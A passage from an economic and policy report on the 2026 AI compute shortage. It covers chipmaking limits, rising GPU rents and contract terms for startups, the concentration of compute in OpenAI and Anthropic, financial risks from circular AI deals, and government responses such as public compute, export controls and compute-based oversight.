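The last limit is the supply of chipmaking machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expected output of about 100 machines a year by 2030. Zeiss could probably make more mirrors with more money, but Patel thought orders would take years to reach a supplier so far up the supply chain. Factories already have most of the machines that will make the chips of 2027, so this limit matters for the end of the decade.

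Europe 2031 used the number of machines to estimate an upper limit on new AI capacity. It assumed there would be about 700 machines by 2031, enough to supply 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI capacity from 2026 onwards if they made only AI chips. If half of them made AI chips, the limit would be 390 to 430 gigawatts, not far above the paper's forecast of about 370.

Patel forecasts that annual additions will rise by about 20 gigawatts every year, to 90 or 100 in 2029. That constant increase is a shrinking share of a growing stock, so keeping additions above the stock depends more each year on better chips. If each new gigawatt holds 34% more H100e than the year before, which matches the historical improvement in the largest systems, additions would be about 1.3 times the year's starting stock in 2027, 1.1 times in 2028 and 0.9 times in 2029.

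## Effects on other users of compute and the government response

Most companies that rent AI chips can't sign a five-year contract for 50 megawatts. In 2026 they had to compete for the capacity that the labs and cloud companies left over, and sellers wanted higher prices and longer commitments.

### What sellers offered startups

In April The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud companies were diverting GPUs to their own teams and biggest customers. Even startups with plenty of venture capital were struggling to rent chips, and the investment firm General Catalyst surveyed the founders it backs about the problem. The details below come from Wallstreetcn's long summary of that report, *算力 “阶级森严”* (2026).

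According to Digital Today, the image-generation startup Krea had rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour, when several cloud companies were competing for its business. When Krea wanted more chips in the spring, some salespeople stopped answering, and those who called back wanted much higher prices and a three-year contract. Krea settled for one year at $3.70 an hour.

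The hourly price rose 32%, but the sum Krea had to promise rose much more. For 300 chips (an illustrative number), the contracts compare like this:

| Contract | Total commitment |
|---|---|
| Six months at $2.80 | $3.7 million |
| One year at $3.70 | $9.7 million |
| Three years at $3.70 | $29.2 million |

Krea had raised $83 million in its whole history, so the three-year contract would have tied up more than a third of that.

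Microsoft began requiring customers who wanted Blackwells to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, which would cost $32 million at Krea's price. It gave priority to its thousand or so largest customers. It also tracked pay-as-you-go customers' GPU use and could take the chips back after a few idle hours. That rule discourages hoarding but is hard on small teams whose work comes in bursts.

Lightning AI, a GPU cloud company, had about 40,000 GPUs and requests for 400,000 from about 40 customers. The customers probably requested more than they needed, since the company's prices had risen by only a little over 25% in six months.

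Customers who can't commit to long contracts also pay more per hour. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly price of a megawatt across contract lengths, using mostly company filings.

| Customer's commitment | Price per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave's short contracts) | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after a first period (SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google) | $22 to $50 million, by the bank HSBC's estimate |
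| Three years (IREN's recent contracts) | Over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN and another cloud company, Nscale) | $9.7 to $18.7 million |

Microsoft signed the cheapest contract, with IREN, in November 2025, before most of the rise in rents, so the table overstates how much a long commitment saves. Even so, a startup that can plan only six months ahead probably pays at least twice as much as a company that can commit to five years.

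Some startups tried to avoid renting. Collide, which makes AI agents for the oil and gas industry, considered spending about $500,000 on its own chips. By November, startups that rent capacity and resell it were buying chips too, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Others raised money to pay for capacity. In September the company behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion, according to The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment*. In July Nvidia offered AI clouds credit support in return for a share of revenue, which gave startups access to Nvidia GPUs they couldn't afford before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*.

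By December, some companies that had committed to leases regretted it. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarised reports that brokers were seeing AI companies quietly resell capacity, including a well-known startup with revenue of tens of millions of dollars a month. Prices on some multi-year leases had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. If a startup had leased 300 chips at $3.70 per chip per hour and the market rate then fell 35%, it would overpay by about $3.4 million a year until the contract ended.

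Indices of short rentals showed much less of this. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) puts Ornn's B200 price at $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. Both reports can be right because they describe different contract lengths. A startup that needs a few chips tomorrow may find them expensive while another can't recover the cost of a three-year lease.

### Universities and smaller countries

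The evidence on academic researchers is thinner and mostly indirect. A research grant is usually a fixed sum, so it buys less computing when rents rise. A $500,000 grant would have rented an H100 for about 294,000 hours at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, but only about 213,000 hours at the March 2026 price of $2.35. A university that needs chips for a month has to pay short-rental prices, which rose more than contract prices.

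Training a large model was out of reach for universities even before the 2026 shortage. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) gives 30.8 million GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 2.8 million for the comparable DeepSeek-V3. At $2.35 an hour, that is $72 million and $6.6 million. The paper also found that researchers in low- and middle-income countries were underrepresented at the three main AI conferences between 2006 and 2025, and that the imbalance had recently grown. It predates the shortage, but access to compute is one plausible reason for it, along with salaries and travel costs.

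Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's AI compute will grow from around 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, when its share of the world total would still be slightly above 5%. The United States would have a little under 70%. The rest of the world, excluding China, would reach about 11%, mostly through very large announced projects in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, India and South Korea.

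These figures cover data centres in a region, whoever owns them. According to the forecast, location matters because foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of compute.

### Will two labs hold most of the world's compute?

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. To illustrate how quickly this could change, it started from 20% and supposed that the two labs quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is then

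20% × (4/3)^t,

which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five (Epoch AI says about 80%). Epoch AI called the illustration naive, and the formula does pass 100% during the sixth year. But the world's stock has since slowed to about 2.6-fold growth a year. If the labs kept quadrupling, they would reach 80% in a little over three years.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said the two labs were taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40% to 50% in 2027, based on contracts already signed. He forecast that if the trend continued, they would control most of the world's usable computing power towards the end of 2028.

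The table tests this using Patel's forecast of new gigawatts. It assumes that each new gigawatt holds 34% more H100e than one added the year before, as in the earlier projection, and that the labs get a typical mix of chips.

| Year | Added worldwide (H100e) | Part taken by the two labs | Their share of the stock at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 29 million | 30% | 24% |
| 2027 | 65 million | 45% | 36% |
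| 2028, if they take half | 122 million | 50% | 43% |
| 2028, if they take three-quarters | 122 million | 75% | 56% |

Given the contracts, they look likely to hold a little over a third of the stock by the end of 2027. To hold half by the end of 2028, they would have to take about 63% of everything added that year, which would require another big increase.

Patel thinks the labs can outbid everyone else because they earn more from the same chips. A megawatt of compute cost them $10 to $15 million a year in most contracts, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt.

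Patel also gave several reasons for doubt. Freely downloadable models set a minimum price for compute, because anyone can rent a rack of chips, run an open model such as Kimi on it and sell the tokens for more than $15 million a megawatt. He thought the labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million a megawatt to take 70% or more of the compute added in 2028. But he expected most compute to sell for less than $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027, so prices would have to rise sharply within a year.

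Three-quarters of 70 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion a year at $25 million a megawatt, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Construction also needs financing. Patel's firm expects about $11 trillion of capital spending between 2024 and 2029, of which roughly $5 trillion would be borrowed.

Google, Amazon and Meta may not want to sell either, since they need chips for their own models, cloud customers and advertising. Meta and SpaceX are building data centres without a tenant, so they can decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out. Patel made this forecast in August, before companies' spending on AI tokens slowed in the autumn and rents fell in November. Either change could weaken the labs' advantage in bidding.

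Even with a majority, the labs would rent most of their compute from companies that compete with them. They would control how the chips are used during the contract, but a supplier could refuse to renew it.

### If a lab couldn't pay

Financial authorities worry about deals in which a supplier finances its own customer. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of 14 such deals since 2023. AI firms received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return, or about 68 cents of finance for each dollar promised.

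The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It put their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans, and is not a forecast of losses.

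If a lab failed, it could reject its contracts in an American bankruptcy, and its suppliers would become creditors who might recover only part of what it owed them. The suppliers would get their chips back, but would have to rent them out just after the market had lost one of its biggest customers.

The neocloud in the earlier loan example could cut the rent it charges by 19% before missing a loan payment. Rents on long leases reportedly fell by 30% to 40% in late 2026 without any lab failing, so a neocloud like this would probably default unless someone had guaranteed its income.

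Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, including promises to pay landlords whose tenants default, according to Parekh. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose a customer, part of its investment and the money it had guaranteed, all at once. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the same risk across the industry, where trouble at a firm that received investment lowers its suppliers' expected revenue, the value of their stakes and the quality of the debt. Stan (2026) reported in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Wu has called this a "triple whammy".

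The damage from a lab's failure depends mostly on why it failed. If its customers left for a rival's better model, the rival would need more chips and might rent the ones the failed lab had been using. If customers were spending less on AI everywhere, there would be little demand for those chips, and the other labs would be in trouble too.

Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money within a year, since its cash and short-term investments are nearly twice the commitments due in that time. OpenAI may be in a weaker position. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that it was struggling to close a funding round, even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion, less than half of its expected compute bill for 2026.

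The borrowing could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. Dylan Patel guessed that Meta, which had recently borrowed at 5% to 6%, would be willing to pay 8%. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, argued that if interest rates rose generally, countries with a lot of short-term debt and little tax revenue, such as Pakistan and Nigeria, might be unable to repay their debts. He compared this to the 1980s, when high American interest rates led about 40 countries to default. Both were guessing about rates several years ahead.

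### What governments can do, and how far they have got

**Public compute.** Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, November 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). At Jensen Huang's estimate of about $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy roughly 0.7 gigawatts, a third of what Europe has now and about 1.4% of the 50 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add in 2027.

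The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's compute by 2030 (EUbusiness, November 2026, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*). Based on Europe 2031's forecast, a 15% share in 2031 would be about 55 gigawatts, 34 more than it forecasts for Europe. At Huang's price per gigawatt, the additional 34 gigawatts would cost $1.7 trillion.

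A target like this would require Europe to build more whenever others did, whatever its own needs, so it fits the definition of an arms race better than most of what the labs do. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues say that countries are adding capacity even where its near-term purpose is unclear, and compare this to the nuclear arms race. Their evidence is a list of large investment plans in China and Europe, which shows that governments are spending at the same time but not that they are responding to each other.

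Public compute can help researchers with access to it, but it doesn't relieve the global shortage. *Europe 2031* assumes that chip makers are already producing nearly as much as they can, so chips for Europe would mostly come out of the American share.

Nvidia is an easier target for competition law than the AI labs. A lab that reserves capacity for its own use is acting like any other customer, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has close to half the market. Nvidia provides over 60% of the world's AI compute, and it reportedly told cloud companies that they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. If that is accurate, Nvidia could decide which startups get compute. Authorities might also ask whether a cloud company that diverts GPUs to its own AI teams is disadvantaging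 customers who compete with those teams. That would be hard to prove in a shortage, when every seller has to turn some customers away.

Export controls have changed who gets compute more than any other government tool. According to Patel, China received 30% to 35% of the computing capacity added in 2022, measured in power, and now receives less than 10%. The effect on Chinese models has been smaller. Patel said most leading Chinese labs have only 100 to 200 megawatts each, but that their models are still not far behind.

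In November the United States also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in South-East Asia. Сизов quotes a neocloud executive who expects this to return about a gigawatt of capacity to the market but doesn't think that is enough to cause a glut. A gigawatt would be about 290,000 B300s, nearly six times the number of chips that Anthropic reportedly handed back to SpaceX. In early December Congress was also moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips to China, according to the site that published Faisal's article.

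The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report large computing clusters and their locations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

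The European threshold is now low for a frontier lab. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, according to Meta, and 30.8 million GPU-hours, so 10^25 takes about 8 million. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that in about five hours. The fullest public account of any lab's future compute is Anthropic's prospectus, which securities law requires for the benefit of investors. (The CFTC's review of compute futures deals with prices and not with who holds the chips.)

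### What reservations could tell a regulator

Because labs reserve compute so early, a regulator who could see their contracts would know the planned size and opening date of a lab's biggest site a year or more ahead. A large training run usually has to fit on one site, so that size and date limit how large a run the lab can do there and how soon.

Patel said Anthropic's initial training of its Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A 200-megawatt site filled with B300s would have about 148,000 H100e, and two months on it would provide roughly seven times the computing time used for Llama 3.1. A regulator who saw a contract for a single linked one-gigawatt cluster could conclude that a much larger run would be possible from the day the cluster opened.

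The regulator couldn't tell whether the lab would use the reserved chips to train a large model. The lab might use them to serve customers or run experiments instead, and may not have decided when it signs. Mythos, for example, used only a small part of Anthropic's compute. The regulator also couldn't predict how capable a model would be from the size of the cluster. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a cluster reserved in 2026 for 2028 could produce a model that would have needed about nine times as much compute when the lab signed.

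A regulator that relied on contracts would learn about some compute too late, such as Anthropic's short-term rentals and its deal for Colossus 1. Google, Meta and SpaceX also own much of the compute they use, and some data centres open late. The regulator would therefore need regular reports on which clusters are running and the size of the largest jobs on them, for both rented and owned chips.

### Whether the race affects safety work

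Patel argues that labs that hold back their best models for safety reasons earn less from each megawatt and can't bid as much for new compute. If he is right, competition for compute puts cautious labs at a disadvantage, because less cautious rivals can afford more chips the next year.

The labs have sometimes been cautious anyway. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, and in September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Rivalry hasn't stopped the labs from delaying a model, but it's unclear from these cases how much more safety work they would do without it.

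Another argument is that scarce compute makes AI development safer. Dylan Patel hopes that limits on money, construction and regulation will slow the arrival of very powerful AI and give society time to adjust. Dwarkesh Patel worries that if rules delay only public releases, a lab could use its best model to build better ones during a six-month wait, while everyone else has only older models. He would prefer limits that also cover what the labs do internally.
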